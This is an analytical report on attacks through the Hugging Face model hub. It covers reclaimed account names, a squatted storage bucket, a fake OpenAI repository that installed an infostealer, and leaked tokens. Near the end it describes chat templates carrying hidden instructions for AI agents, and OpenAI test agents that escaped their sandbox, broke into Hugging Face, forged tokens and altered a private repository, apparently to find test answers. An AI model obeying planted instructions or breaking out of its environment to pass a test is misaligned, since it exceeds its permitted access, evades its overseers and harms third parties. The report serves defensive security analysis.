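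The researchers registered one of these names, created a model under the old address and put a reverse shell in it. When Vertex AI deployed the model, the shell connected to their server and gave them access to the container running it. The container was isolated, with its own files and restricted rights. It served only this deployment and had limited scope within Google's cloud. An attacker there could presumably have read what the customer sent to the model and changed its answers. Saraf and Balassiano don't report gaining access to anything beyond the container.

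They then did the same on Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's equivalent service. Its catalogue included several models whose authors no longer had accounts, so they registered one of the names and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell. The shell again worked when the model was deployed, and gave them the same permissions as the Azure endpoint (the running service that answers requests to the model). They describe this as a first foothold in the customer's Azure environment. How much an attacker could do from there would depend on what the customer allowed the endpoint to reach.

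The tests therefore showed that whoever owned the name could run code inside a customer's deployment, but not that they could reach other customers or Google's and Microsoft's own systems. The two researchers don't say whether the models they replaced had been deleted or transferred. If the owners had deleted them, customers who tried to deploy those models before the test would presumably have got an error, and few people can have depended on them.

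The researchers removed both backdoors after showing that the attack worked, and they published under their own names, so these cases were demonstrations. Until the backdoors were removed, however, an address that Google's catalogue offered as verified led to a model with a working reverse shell, as did an address in Microsoft's catalogue. Saraf and Balassiano don't say how long the backdoored models were available or whether anyone else deployed them.

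### Projects on GitHub and models on Kaggle

For the third test, the researchers searched GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, for projects that fetch models from Hugging Face. They extracted the model names and checked whether the model authors' account names were free to register. Thousands of projects, including several popular ones and some from prominent organisations, referred to at least one model whose author's name was available. One popular project used such a model by default, so users who didn't choose a model would get that one. Some projects pointed to transferred models and still worked normally.

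The researchers sensibly withheld the names, but they also left out most of the numbers needed to judge how serious the problem is, including how many different models were named, what share of the projects still worked, and how many people run them. Thousands of projects could all refer to a few dozen models, and GitHub contains a lot of code that nobody uses any more. The researchers also found reclaimable names in documentation and example notebooks, where they do no harm until somebody runs the example. The finding shows that an attacker would have many places to choose from, but not how many victims there would be.

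Saraf and Balassiano also looked at Kaggle, which offers thousands of models that originally came from Hugging Face. Several came from names that anyone could register, which Saraf and Balassiano call an immediate risk to Kaggle's users, though they didn't test it. If Kaggle stores its own copies, a takeover on Hugging Face would change nothing there until Kaggle next imported the model. Still, a malicious file could reach people this way who don't know that their model came from Hugging Face.

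### The warning from 2023

Another security company, Legit Security, had described much the same weakness two years earlier and called it AI Jacking. Security Boulevard's *Legit Discovers “AI Jacking” Vulnerability in Popular Hugging Face AI Platform* (2023) republished the findings that October. Legit renamed a test account, confirmed that the hub redirected requests to the new name, and then found that anyone could register the old one.

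Hugging Face has no public record of former names, so Legit Security had to reconstruct one. According to the company's *Tens of Thousands of Developers Were Potentially Impacted*, its researchers collected lists of models from old copies of the site in the Wayback Machine, a web archive. They then requested each old address and checked whether the hub redirected them to a different account. They found tens of vulnerable accounts and suspected there were many more, because the archive hadn't saved every page.

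One abandoned name was sberbank-ai, whose owner had renamed the account ai-forever. Legit Security took over the old name. The account's models had more than 250,000 downloads in total, but that figure is an upper limit on the attack's reach, which was probably much smaller, because it counts past downloads and only people still using the old address would have received files from the new owner. The Information's *Watch Out for Model Hijacking* reported that Legit had proved that hundreds of thousands of developers' apps could quickly be corrupted. The download figure doesn't support this, since one app can account for thousands of downloads.

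Hugging Face told Legit that it already had a mechanism for retiring the old names of popular accounts. The mechanism had missed sberbank-ai, and Hugging Face added that name by hand after the report. The Information describes the system as automatic for the most popular models and manual for the rest. Hugging Face declined to comment to the publication. Legit's co-founder, Liav Caspi, doubted that the manual part could keep up, and Saraf and Balassiano's results two years later suggest that he was right, at least about names that were less prominent on the hub but still appeared in Google's and Microsoft's catalogues.

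Legit had advised Hugging Face to copy GitHub's rule for retiring old project addresses. According to GitHub's *Username reference*, when a user renames an account, GitHub permanently blocks anyone from reusing the old address of any public project that people had copied more than 100 times in the previous week. The rule still leaves gaps, because it depends on one week's traffic, and a deleted account's name becomes available after 90 days. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found 1,379 dead links to tools for MCP, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. Of these links, 212 pointed to GitHub accounts that anyone could register.

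### What the companies have changed

Google made the clearest change after Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem in February 2025. It now scans its catalogue every day for models whose authors have disappeared and marks them "verification unsuccessful", and customers can't deploy them. The scan should stop the attack in the form the researchers used. It may not stop an attacker who registers a name within hours of it becoming available, because the account would exist again by the next scan. Google hasn't said publicly whether it also compares the new account with the old one.

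Microsoft's changes are harder to link to the report. SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* says the researchers notified Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, but it mentions only Google's response. In May 2025, after the report to Google but before publication, Microsoft and Hugging Face announced a larger collection of over 10,000 models on Azure. According to Hugging Face (2025), the collection accepts only models that have passed the hub's security scans, store their weights as safetensors and need no code from the repository. These rules would block a reverse shell like the one Unit 42 used, but not altered weights.

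A more useful change came in 2026, when Microsoft introduced a new service for running open models. According to Hugging Face (2026), Microsoft downloads a model's weights from the hub once, checks them against the model's published description and keeps them in its own storage. Customers' deployments then don't need to contact Hugging Face, so they wouldn't be affected if someone later took over the model's name. This removes the weakness for models supplied this way, provided that the first download was genuine. The companies don't present the service as a response to Unit 42, and the collection was still in preview in July 2026.

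Hugging Face doesn't seem to have announced a general fix. Saraf and Balassiano wrote in September 2025 that the risk still existed. In the forum thread on changing usernames, which ran into the summer of 2026, a user searched the public documentation and found nothing on whether the hub keeps an organisation's old name as a redirect or for how long. Hugging Face's *Changelog* for 28 May to 30 June 2026 lists no change to how it treats old names, though it covers only about five weeks. The hub could be reserving more names than before without announcing it.

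People sometimes have legitimate reasons to reuse a name. On the same forum, the user MaxwellMeyer had registered the name PramaLLC for a personal account and wanted it for an organisation. Hugging Face's staff renamed the personal account, which freed the name for the organisation. A rule that retired every abandoned name would prevent this and would also let people use up good names by opening and deleting accounts. GitHub retires only the addresses that many people use, which seems a fair compromise if the threshold is low enough.

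Retiring account names would not fix a related weakness in Spaces, the apps that people host on Hugging Face. The direct web address of an app joins the account name and the app name with a hyphen, so an account "blue" with an app "sky-map" gets the same address as an account "blue-sky" with an app "map". *Your Space is My Zone*, a 2026 study, found that an attacker could use such a clash to take over the address of a deleted app that other websites still display. The study counted 5,069 deleted apps in 30 days in spring 2025 and found nine websites open to this attack, which it calls a lower bound. The attack puts the attacker's page inside somebody else's website and doesn't affect models.

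### A storage name claimed in advance

In June 2026 Unit 42 published another attack on Vertex AI that relied on a name. *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) describes how an attacker could replace a customer's model while the customer was uploading it. The model wasn't on a public hub, but the mistake was similar, because Google's software trusted a storage location by its name without checking who owned it.

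When a customer uploads a model to Vertex AI, Google's Python library first copies it to a bucket, a folder in Google's cloud storage. If the customer didn't choose a bucket, the library built a name from the customer's project ID and the region, such as my-project-vertex-staging-us-central1. It checked whether a bucket with that name existed and created one if it didn't. Bucket names are unique across Google's cloud, so an attacker who knew the project ID could create the bucket first, in their own project. The library would then upload the customer's model to the attacker's bucket.

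The attacker then had about two and a half seconds to replace the file before Vertex AI read it. Hadad wrote a program that ran whenever a file arrived. In his recorded run, it detected the upload after 0.8 seconds and had replaced the model with a malicious pickle-based file after 1.4 seconds. Vertex AI read the replacement about a second later. When the customer deployed the model, the payload ran and sent out the serving machine's access credentials. Even without the replacement, the attacker would have received a copy of the customer's model.

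The attack worked only if the default bucket did not yet exist in that region, which normally meant that the customer was new to Vertex AI there. The customer also had to leave the bucket setting blank, and the attacker had to know the project ID, which is often public.

The stolen credentials gave more access than the 2025 test had. In Hadad's test environment, he could use them to read the model files of other deployments in the same Google-run project, including a complete trained model. He could also open internal logs and list the names of the customer's database tables, though not their contents. Saraf and Balassiano had described their container on Vertex AI as limited in scope, and they may have underestimated what an attacker could do from it. But the two tests used different deployment methods, so the permissions may have differed too.

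Hadad reported the flaw on 5 March 2026, and Google gave it top severity. The first fix, released on 31 March, added a random string to the bucket's name so that nobody could guess it. The second, released on 15 April, made the library check that the bucket belongs to the customer. Hadad tested versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0 of the library, but the first fix came in version 1.144.0, so the versions in between were probably vulnerable too. Customers need version 1.148.0 or later to get both fixes.

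A model hub can't use the first of these fixes, because people need to read and remember a model's address. It could do something like the second, such as having its download library warn users when an address has changed owner. Until it does, developers have to check for themselves that they are getting the files they expect.

### How far pinning and private copies help

The simplest safeguard is to pin the download to a commit hash. Hugging Face gave this advice in response to AI Jacking, according to Legit Security, and Saraf and Balassiano repeat it. After a takeover, the pinned download should fail, so the developer usually gets neither the trusted model nor the replacement, and the program stops working until somebody finds another source. SC Media slightly overstates the protection when it writes that pinning ensures a developer gets only the trusted version even if the name changes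 hands.

An attacker who had kept a complete copy of the original repository could upload it with its history, which would restore the old hash. This wouldn't help the attacker, because a download pinned to that hash would deliver the original files.

Pinning only works if the person who writes the code does it. People who deploy a model from a cloud catalogue rely on the catalogue's operator to have pinned it, and people who install a popular GitHub project rely on the project's authors. The example code that most people copy doesn't pin the model.

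Saraf and Balassiano recommend that organisations with sensitive systems check a model, copy it to their own storage, and load it only from there. They can then keep loading the same model whatever happens to its name on the hub. Microsoft's new service does the same for its customers. The main drawbacks are storage and upkeep, since a private copy doesn't receive the publisher's corrections.

Hugging Face also lets users duplicate a repository into their own account. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, duplicating a model collapses its Git history, so the original commit hashes no longer apply and the developer has to pin a new one. If the developer's company later deletes or renames the account that holds the duplicate, the copy becomes open to the same attack.

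Some of the other advice is easier to follow. Legit Security suggests replacing any address that redirects with the address it leads to, which removes the risk from the transfer variant. It also recommends leaving off trust_remote_code, a setting in the Transformers library that allows Python code from the repository to run. A hijacked repository then has one fewer way to run code, but it can still deliver a malicious pickle file to software that accepts one, or altered weights to anyone.

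### Whether anyone has used the flaw

Nobody has publicly documented a hostile takeover of a model name by re-registration. Saraf and Balassiano don't describe one and neither does Legit Security, although Legit Security and the pair's employer both sell protection against this kind of attack and would have had good reason to mention one. The only people known to have registered abandoned model names to show or exploit the weakness are researchers at these two companies.

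This is weaker evidence than it might seem, because a takeover would be hard to see from outside. The victim's records would show an ordinary download from the usual address. The hub publishes no history of who has owned a name, and the scans of whole hubs recorded what files did but didn't include a check for previous owners of the account names. Most of the malicious accounts found in those scans are not named, though the ones that are, such as star23 and LQCTestingSpace, don't look like the names of former publishers.

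Hugging Face is in the best position to settle the question, because it presumably knows which names it has released, who registered them again, and whether the new owners uploaded models under the old addresses. It hasn't published a check of whether this happened.

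## The fake OpenAI repository of May 2026

In late April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small open model that finds personal information in text and blanks it out. Soon afterwards, somebody uploaded an imitation to Hugging Face under a new name, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, with a script that installed an infostealer on Windows computers. The imitation was among the hub's top trending repositories when HiddenLayer reported it on 7 May.

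### A copied page with one change

The real model's address is openai/privacy-filter. The attackers kept the model name and replaced the account name with one that sounds like a home for open-source software. PoisonGPT's makers had dropped a single letter from a real name, but this account name was plainly different from OpenAI's, so the attackers had to rely on the page to convince visitors. HiddenLayer found that the attackers had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's own PDF about the model, so a cautious visitor who followed the link would have reached a genuine document.

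The copy differed in one place, where it told users to clone the repository (download all its files) and then run start.bat on Windows or loader.py on Linux or macOS. According to the security news site The Hacker News (2026), the page presented this as the way to install whatever the model needed and start it. New models often need some setup, so the request wouldn't have looked strange.

On Windows, running the script set off a chain of downloads:

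1. The script first ran decoy code, with a dummy model and made-up training output, so that it looked like an ordinary loader. It then called a function whose name suggested a check for damaged files. This function turned off the check on websites' security certificates and fetched a short text from a public site where anyone can post data.
2. The text contained a command, which the script ran in a hidden PowerShell window. The command downloaded a second script.
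3. The second script asked for administrator rights through the usual Windows prompt. It then downloaded the infostealer and told Microsoft's antivirus program to ignore it.
4. Finally it created a scheduled task with a name like that of the updater for Microsoft's Edge browser. The task started the infostealer with the highest rights on the machine, and the script deleted the task two seconds later.

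On Linux and macOS the hidden PowerShell command failed without an error message, so those users probably saw nothing but the decoy.

The attackers kept the command outside the hub, so they could change the malware at any time without uploading anything to the repository. This defeats two of the usual safeguards. The hub scans files when somebody uploads a change, so changing the malware would not trigger a scan. Pinning the download to a commit hash would have fixed the contents of loader.py but not what it fetched.

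### What the infostealer took

The last file in the chain, a program of about one megabyte, took saved passwords, cookies, history and autofill entries from browsers. It also copied Discord login data, cryptocurrency wallets and the phrases that unlock them, and credentials for reaching other machines over SSH, VPN and FTP. It took a screenshot of every monitor, packed everything together and sent it to the attackers' server.

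The cookies may be more useful to a thief than the passwords. A session cookie marks a user as already logged in, so whoever steals it can often get into the account without a password or a second factor, such as a code sent to a phone. HiddenLayer therefore advised anyone who had run the script on Windows to treat the machine as fully compromised, reinstall the operating system, replace every credential stored on the machine, and move any cryptocurrency to a wallet made on a clean device.

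The program also checked for signs that it was on a researcher's test machine, such as a small disk, little memory or a running debugger. HiddenLayer still got it to send out data in a sandbox (an isolated test machine). On the evening of 7 May, a test on ANY.RUN (2026), a service for examining suspicious files, also identified the program at the attackers' download address as a stealer.

Punto Informatico's *Privacy Filter su Hugging Face, ma è la versione infetta*, an Italian news report, says the scheduled task was meant to keep the malware on the computer. HiddenLayer found that the task did not serve this purpose, because it was gone before any restart. The attackers had little need to keep the infostealer there once it had sent the data.

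### An attack without a model

The attack did not depend on the model's weights. HiddenLayer describes no tampering with them and no payload in a weights file, and the "model" inside loader.py was a dummy. The infection came from running the script, so, as far as the published analysis shows, people who only downloaded the files were not infected.

Most of the defences described so far would therefore have made no difference. Safetensors and PyTorch's restricted loader protect a program only while it reads the weights, and comparing the weights with OpenAI's originals could at best have shown that they were identical. Older checks would have helped, such as looking at the account name, or reading loader.py and noticing that it turned off certificate checks, which a model loader has no obvious reason to do.

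The fake OpenAI repository was an ordinary malware campaign that used an AI model's name and the hub's reputation to attract victims. The day after HiddenLayer's report, The Next Web published an article about hundreds of malicious models that didn't mention the repository, although it was far more clearly an attack on users than most of the files the article counted.

### How Hugging Face counts a download

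Before Hugging Face disabled the repository, it showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes, all within 18 hours, and had reached first place in the trending list. TechRadar's *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* reported this as malware on "more than 240,000 computers", but Hugging Face's download figure doesn't count computers or people.

A model repository can contain dozens of files, so counting requests for every file would count a single download many times. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the hub instead counts only requests for certain files, which it calls query files. The usual one is config.json, a small settings file that most models have. Every request for a query file adds one to the total, including HEAD requests, which return information about a file but not its contents. The total can therefore rise without anyone downloading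 the model.

The hub also counts repeated requests from the same person separately. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*, a guide for organisations that publish models, states that download figures "are not deduplicated by user", so a developer's test system that fetches a model afresh 50 times a day adds 50 downloads a day. For models in the GGUF format, the hub counts every file, so someone who clones a repository with ten GGUF versions of a model adds ten downloads.

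The hub counts dataset downloads more strictly than model downloads. According to Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats*, it treats everything that one IP address downloads within five minutes as a single download. One machine could therefore add about 216 downloads in 18 hours, and an attacker would need more than 1,100 addresses to reach 244,000 in that time. Under the rule for models, one program sending four requests a second would reach that total in 17 hours.

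Even Hugging Face's download totals are not final. In a forum thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, users noticed that the all-time totals of several models had dropped from one day to the next, which a simple running count cannot do. One reply suggests that the hub may be correcting or filtering the numbers afterwards, but nobody outside the company can confirm this.

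### Buying first place

HiddenLayer concluded that the attackers had almost certainly inflated the numbers. Its published evidence is about the likes. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, 153 had an adjective, a noun and four digits, and only ten fitted neither pattern. A real person might choose a name like these, but 98.5% of a large group of real users would not, so a program probably created nearly all of the accounts.

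The evidence that the downloads were faked is more indirect, because HiddenLayer doesn't show where the requests came from. But it would be odd for attackers to fake the likes and not the download count, which is much easier to inflate, and a quarter of a million interested people would have left more than ten genuine likes. HiddenLayer called the downloads "likely artificially inflated" in the first version of its warning, written while the repository was still online.

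The likes may have mattered more than the downloads for the ranking. According to an older description of a dataset on the hub that records trending repositories, the list reflects likes from the previous week, and some users might be tempted to generate fake ones. If that still held in 2026, a few hundred fake accounts were enough to put the repository on the trending page, and the download figure served to reassure those who clicked.

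The fake popularity makes the number of real visitors hard to estimate. But it put the page at the top of the list, and some people who saw a new OpenAI model there must have been curious.

### No confirmed victims

Nobody has publicly identified a person or organisation that lost data to the fake Privacy Filter. A victim had to find the page, download the files to a Windows computer, run the script and, unless they already had administrator rights, presumably approve a prompt requesting them. Some people would have stopped at each step. Punto Informatico reported that the exact number of victims was unknown and that the accounts behind the figures might be fake. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that reposted a news story on the case, also warned readers not to treat downloads as confirmed infections.

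The lack of named victims is weak evidence that there were none. Infostealers usually work without the victim noticing, and someone who finds their wallet empty a month later may never connect it with a script they ran once. A cautious estimate is that the attack reached between a handful and a few thousand people, and even the upper figure is a guess.

The attackers and Hugging Face could both make better estimates. The attackers' server received the stolen data, so its records would show roughly how many machines had sent any. Hugging Face could at least count the downloaders. It sells large publishers a log of individual requests for their models, including a scrambled user ID or internet address, the country and the program that made the request. The same records for Open-OSS/privacy-filter would show whether, say, 200,000 requests came from one machine or 200,000. Hugging Face doesn't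 seem to have published such a count.

Hugging Face acted quickly once it knew. HiddenLayer published its first warning on the afternoon of 7 May, while the repository was still online. By the early morning of 8 May, Pacific time, HiddenLayer had updated the warning to say that Hugging Face had removed the repository for breaking its terms of service. According to the story on MEXC, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI had made a public statement when the story was written, around mid-May.

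### Six earlier repositories

Some of the suspicious accounts that liked the fake Privacy Filter also followed an account called anthfu. HiddenLayer found six repositories there, all uploaded on 24 April 2026, each with a loader.py that worked in nearly the same way. They fetched their command from the same address as the later Privacy Filter repository, which is strong evidence of a single operator. The shared address also let the attackers change the malware behind all seven repositories by editing one text on one website.

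The six names were based on those of models that people were searching for at the time. One was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the name of the Chinese company's model. Others combined several well-known names, such as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-Claude-4.6-Opus-Reasoning-Distilled-GGUF, implying a Qwen model trained on the answers of Anthropic's Claude. Hobbyists publish many genuine models with names like this, so an unfamiliar account name would have raised less suspicion here than on a model supposedly from OpenAI.

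HiddenLayer gives no download figures for the six linked repositories. They had been online for 13 days when it published its report, while the fake Privacy Filter was online for less than a day, but they weren't on the trending list and may have had very few visitors. The ModelShield researchers don't list the fake Privacy Filter or any of the six as real malware. TechRadar reports that the linked repositories have also been taken down.

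### A possible link to npm

The case may be connected to malware on npm, the public registry from which JavaScript programmers download packages. On 26 April, the domain that later supplied the infostealer was supplying a different Windows program. That program contacted a control server that the security company Panther had described in its research on a malicious npm package called trevlo. Installing trevlo automatically ran a hidden script, which downloaded a tool known as ValleyRAT or Winos 4.0 that lets an attacker control the victim's computer remotely.

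HiddenLayer calls the two campaigns "possibly linked" and thinks they are likely part of a broader operation against open-source software, but it doesn't name a group. The Hacker News reports that security researchers attribute ValleyRAT exclusively to Silver Fox, a Chinese hacking group. This doesn't establish that Silver Fox made the fake OpenAI repository. The infostealer in that repository was not ValleyRAT, and it sent its data to a different server. The domain might also belong to somebody who distributes malware for several customers, in which case the two programs could have different owners.

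The shared domain is still better evidence than anything in the earlier reverse-shell cases, where investigators had little more than a server's location. It suggests that one operator or supplier uses model hubs and package registries interchangeably to distribute malware. But nobody has named the people behind the repository, and the link to Silver Fox remains an unconfirmed lead.

### Malware that only used the hub for storage

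Hugging Face has also appeared in reports of malware whose victims were not looking for a model and had no reason to know what Hugging Face is. In early 2026, the security company Bitdefender reported the largest documented example, which targeted Android phones.

According to TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Repositories Abused in New Android Malware Campaign* (2026), the victim probably saw an advertisement claiming that their phone was infected and offering a free security app called TrustBastion. Once installed, the app required an update, using screens that imitated Google Play. TechRadar's *Hugging Face platform hijacked to send out Android malware* reports that the app then contacted a server outside the hub, which redirected it to the real malware, a file in a Hugging Face repository. The malware requested Android's accessibility permission, which is meant for people who need help using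 a phone, and used it to record the screen, capture the lock-screen password and show fake login pages for the payment apps Alipay and WeChat.

Hugging Face gave the attackers free storage at an address that few security filters would block. They uploaded a slightly different version of the file about every 15 minutes, because antivirus programs recognise much malware by comparing files with known samples, and a new version would match none of them. Hugging Face scanned uploads with ClamAV, but this did not stop the attackers.

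When Bitdefender examined the repository, it was about 29 days old and had more than 6,000 commits, or saved changes. One new version every 15 minutes would make about 2,800, so the number of distinct malware files was probably in the low thousands rather than 6,000. The commits reflect the activity of the attackers' software, though TechRadar cites them as a sign that the campaign was successful. Neither TechRadar nor Bitdefender gives a number of infected phones. The repository disappeared in late December 2025, and another soon appeared with the same code under a new app name, Premium Club. Hugging Face removed the files after Bitdefender reported them.

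*js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes another group that stored stolen data on Hugging Face. The group operated a malicious npm package and had already been keeping malware on the hub. By April 2026, newer versions of the package were also uploading the stolen data to private Hugging Face datasets. A company monitoring its network would have seen an employee's computer uploading files to a well-known AI site, which is normal in many offices.

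These cases count as criminal abuse of Hugging Face, but they are very weak evidence about the risk of downloading a model. The attackers could have used almost any large file-hosting site. The fake Privacy Filter is more relevant to that risk because its victims came to the hub for a model.

### Copies of the method in November 2026

In late November JFrog found attackers using the hub to lead people to malware. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that they had made at least 3,501 Spaces from 175 accounts, along with 201 model repositories, some of them empty. The pages offered cheats for the game Roblox and sent visitors through GitHub to a website with instructions to paste a command into Windows. The command installed an infostealer. These attackers also faked popularity, using accounts that gave each other about 340,000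 GitHub stars. Hugging Face disabled the Spaces after JFrog's report.

In the same month the security researcher Düzgün, who had examined 3.27 million public repositories, reported five on Hugging Face in which the model itself was part of the attack. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a Russian news article, explains the method. The attackers added a Windows program to the end of a GGUF file, after the weights, in a part of the file that is not read when the model runs. They then altered the chat template so that the model began every answer with a PowerShell command. Chatting with the model did no harm unless the user ran the command, which extracted the program from the model file and started it. The program stole browser passwords, recorded keystrokes and took pictures through the webcam.

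Researchers had shown earlier in 2026 that a poisoned chat template could get past the hub's scanners, and the attackers exploited the same weakness. The weights were apparently untouched. The model gave the attackers' advice because the template contained instructions to do so, and the same weights with a clean template would have been harmless.

According to *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, a Hong Kong news article (黃, 2026), the five repositories had 2,428 downloads by 27 November and 2,807 when Hugging Face removed them two days later. The number at risk was probably much smaller. 黃 reports that the attackers first offered working models without the trap and changed the template only on 26 November, after people had begun to trust them, so most of the downloads may date from before the change. A user who had pinned an earlier commit would have kept the old template.

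Two of the five repositories worked this way. The other three, from a second account, had no program in the file. Their templates contained hidden instructions for AI agents (programs that can operate a computer on the user's behalf) to download and run a script when certain words appeared in the conversation. An agent with permission to run commands without asking could have done this without the user seeing anything. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so nobody knows what it would have done.

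## Break-ins at the hub and stolen access to trusted accounts

The attackers behind the fake Privacy Filter had to copy a page and fake hundreds of likes to get their upload noticed. Someone who controls a respected publisher's account, or the hub itself, can replace the files at an address people already use without doing any of this. Registering an abandoned name has a similar effect, but it doesn't work against publishers that are still active.

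No public report has confirmed that anyone has replaced a trusted model on Hugging Face in this way. But at least four times since 2023, outsiders have had enough access to do it, or nearly enough.

### Access tokens in public code

Developers often give a program an access token so it can download private models or upload new versions, and some then publish the program with the token still in it.

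In November 2023 Lasso Security began searching Hugging Face and GitHub for exposed Hugging Face API tokens. Lanyado (2023) published the results that December in *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*. According to SecurityWeek, the search found 1,681 valid tokens, which gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and VMware.

A read-only token may expose private models, but its holder can't change anything. In Lasso's collection, 655 tokens (about 39%) also allowed writing, and 77 of those allowed it for an organisation's repositories. The Decoder's *Lasso Security investigation uncovers major HuggingFace API token exposure* reports that Lasso had full access to the repositories of three well-known language models, Meta's Llama, Bloom and Pythia. Pythia comes from EleutherAI, whose name Mithril Security had misspelled by one letter for PoisonGPT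 a few months earlier. With write access, an attacker could have put an altered model at the real address, without relying on users to miss a misspelled name.

According to The Decoder, an attacker could have altered the models or poisoned the 14 datasets that the tokens allowed Lasso to change, but nobody has publicly identified a model or dataset altered with one of these tokens. Lasso's search couldn't show whether this had happened, because it revealed which tokens still worked, not who else had copied them. An upload with a stolen token looks like an upload by the real owner, so each organisation would have had to check its own commit history and ask its staff about any unfamiliar changes.

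Lanyado writes that the leak left millions of users vulnerable. That number is best read as an upper limit, because a replaced file would have reached only users whose programs downloaded it before someone noticed the change.

### The service that converts models to safetensors

In February 2024 HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could reach trusted repositories through one of Hugging Face's own safety measures, a service that converts pickle models to safetensors. An automated account called SFconvertbot sends the converted file to the model's owner as a pull request, a proposed change that takes effect only if the owner accepts it.

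Hugging Face's Safetensors conversion service has to open a pickle file to convert it, and opening a pickle file can run code. HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* reports that, with only a malicious model of the kind the service converts, the researchers could send pull requests to any repository on the hub in the name of the service's bot. An attacker could also hijack any model that a user submitted for conversion, according to The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Vulnerability* (2024).

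The two abilities are not equally dangerous to a popular model. A false pull request does nothing until the owner accepts it, but an owner would have had little reason to refuse one, because the bot belonged to Hugging Face and nobody can check a weights file by reading its long list of numbers. HiddenLayer's press release, *Supply Chain Vulnerability Impacts Millions of Users on the Hugging Face Platform*, notes that Google and Microsoft had accepted the bot's proposals before and that the two companies had 905 models on the hub. That figure covers all their models there, and the bot may have converted far fewer.

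A safetensors file can't run code, so an attacker who used this route to deliver one would have had to alter the weights, as Mithril did. Conversion should leave the weights unchanged, so the owner could have caught this fairly easily by loading the old and new files on an isolated machine and comparing them. Checking would be harder if the owner had deleted the pickle version.

HiddenLayer described the flaw under its own name, so this case is a demonstration rather than an attack. No public report seems to identify a model that a hostile actor altered through the service.

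### Secrets stored in Spaces

People who host an app on Hugging Face Spaces can store secrets with it, such as the passwords and access keys the app needs. In 2024 Hugging Face detected an intruder in Spaces. According to its *Space secrets leak disclosure*, the company suspected that the intruder had read some of the secrets. It revoked the hub tokens it found among them, emailed their owners and brought in outside forensic specialists.

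This was a real break-in by someone unknown, unlike the Lasso and HiddenLayer cases, but it gave less direct access to the models. To replace one, the intruder would have had to find a hub token among the secrets that allowed writing to a repository worth attacking, and use it before Hugging Face revoked it. Some of the secrets were hub tokens, but the extent of the attack was unknown when TechTarget's *Hugging Face tokens exposed, attack scope unknown* was published, and Hugging Face doesn't seem to have published a fuller account since.

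The changes that followed would also have helped against leaked tokens. SC Media reported that Hugging Face removed organisation-wide tokens to make actions easier to trace, added a key management system for secrets, and planned to replace the older read and write tokens with fine-grained ones, which an owner can limit to particular tasks. Someone who steals a token limited to one repository can't use it to change the organisation's other models.

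### What the OpenAI agents reached in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems, apparently to find the answers to the test.

According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the agents ran commands on 41 of the machines that process datasets for the hub, gained full control of at least one of the underlying computers, and collected credentials for several internal systems. They also downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. Because the machines they started from handle datasets, none of this gave them direct access to the stored models, but they had obtained several things that could have helped them get it.

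Before the break-in, one agent had found 14 users' tokens in a public dataset on the hub. It confirmed write access to the accounts and shared the tokens with the other agents. Lasso had reported leaks of the same kind more than two and a half years earlier. OpenAI doesn't name the accounts, so outsiders can't tell whether any belonged to the publisher of a popular model.

During the break-in, an agent used Hugging Face's own signing material, the secret data that marks a token as genuine, to forge a token. It then used the token to download a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account. This is probably the most serious detail for anyone who relies on the hub, because the attack didn't require a user to be careless. OpenAI doesn't say whether the agents could have forged tokens for uploading files to other people's repositories.

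The agents also reached Hugging Face's source code. The company publishes the Python packages that many people use to download and load models, so a hidden change to those packages could affect any model they handle. One agent modified a private source repository and opened a draft pull request there, which triggered Hugging Face's automated tests. The change never became part of a release.

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a post on Dubach's personal blog, uses Hugging Face's published record to describe how far the agents got. The company's controls blocked 84 operations against its stores of credentials and cluster keys, but the agents still read one secret object containing 136 keys. Dubach argues that access, modification and publication should be reported separately, because the agents did obtain write permission, which the statement "no unauthorized package shipped"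 doesn't rule out.

### What Hugging Face checked

Hugging Face cut off the intruder on 13 July and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew that the agents were OpenAI's. The company said it had verified that its own packages and container images (ready-made bundles of software) were clean. For public models, datasets and Spaces, it said only that it had found "no evidence of tampering". This is a weaker claim than a completed check, and the company made it after three days in which it had also been rebuilding the affected machines.

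On 27 July, Hugging Face published a fuller statement, the technical timeline *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to its summary, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a link to the hacking tests. The company said that no other "customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces, or packages were affected".

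This account rests on Hugging Face's reconstruction of what the agents did. The company retrieved some of the agents' logs from a hijacked machine elsewhere that they had used as their base. It matched these with its own platform logs and recovered about 17,600 actions taken between 9 and 13 July. Many of the agents' programs were encrypted, and the company deciphered most of them with the help of an open language model.

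This is good evidence about the actions it covers. An investigator with both the attacker's logs and the victim's knows much more than one with only the victim's, and in the earlier cases on the hub nobody had either. But the count includes only the actions the company could recover, and the company didn't decipher every program. Dubach calls such findings bounded and gives the example of the database, where Hugging Face found no writes from the machines it examined.

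Another check would be to compare the hosted models themselves with copies from before 9 July. Neither the notice nor the timeline's summary mentions such a comparison. Checking the whole hub would be a large job, but it would be manageable to start with the small fraction of repositories that accounts for nearly all downloads.

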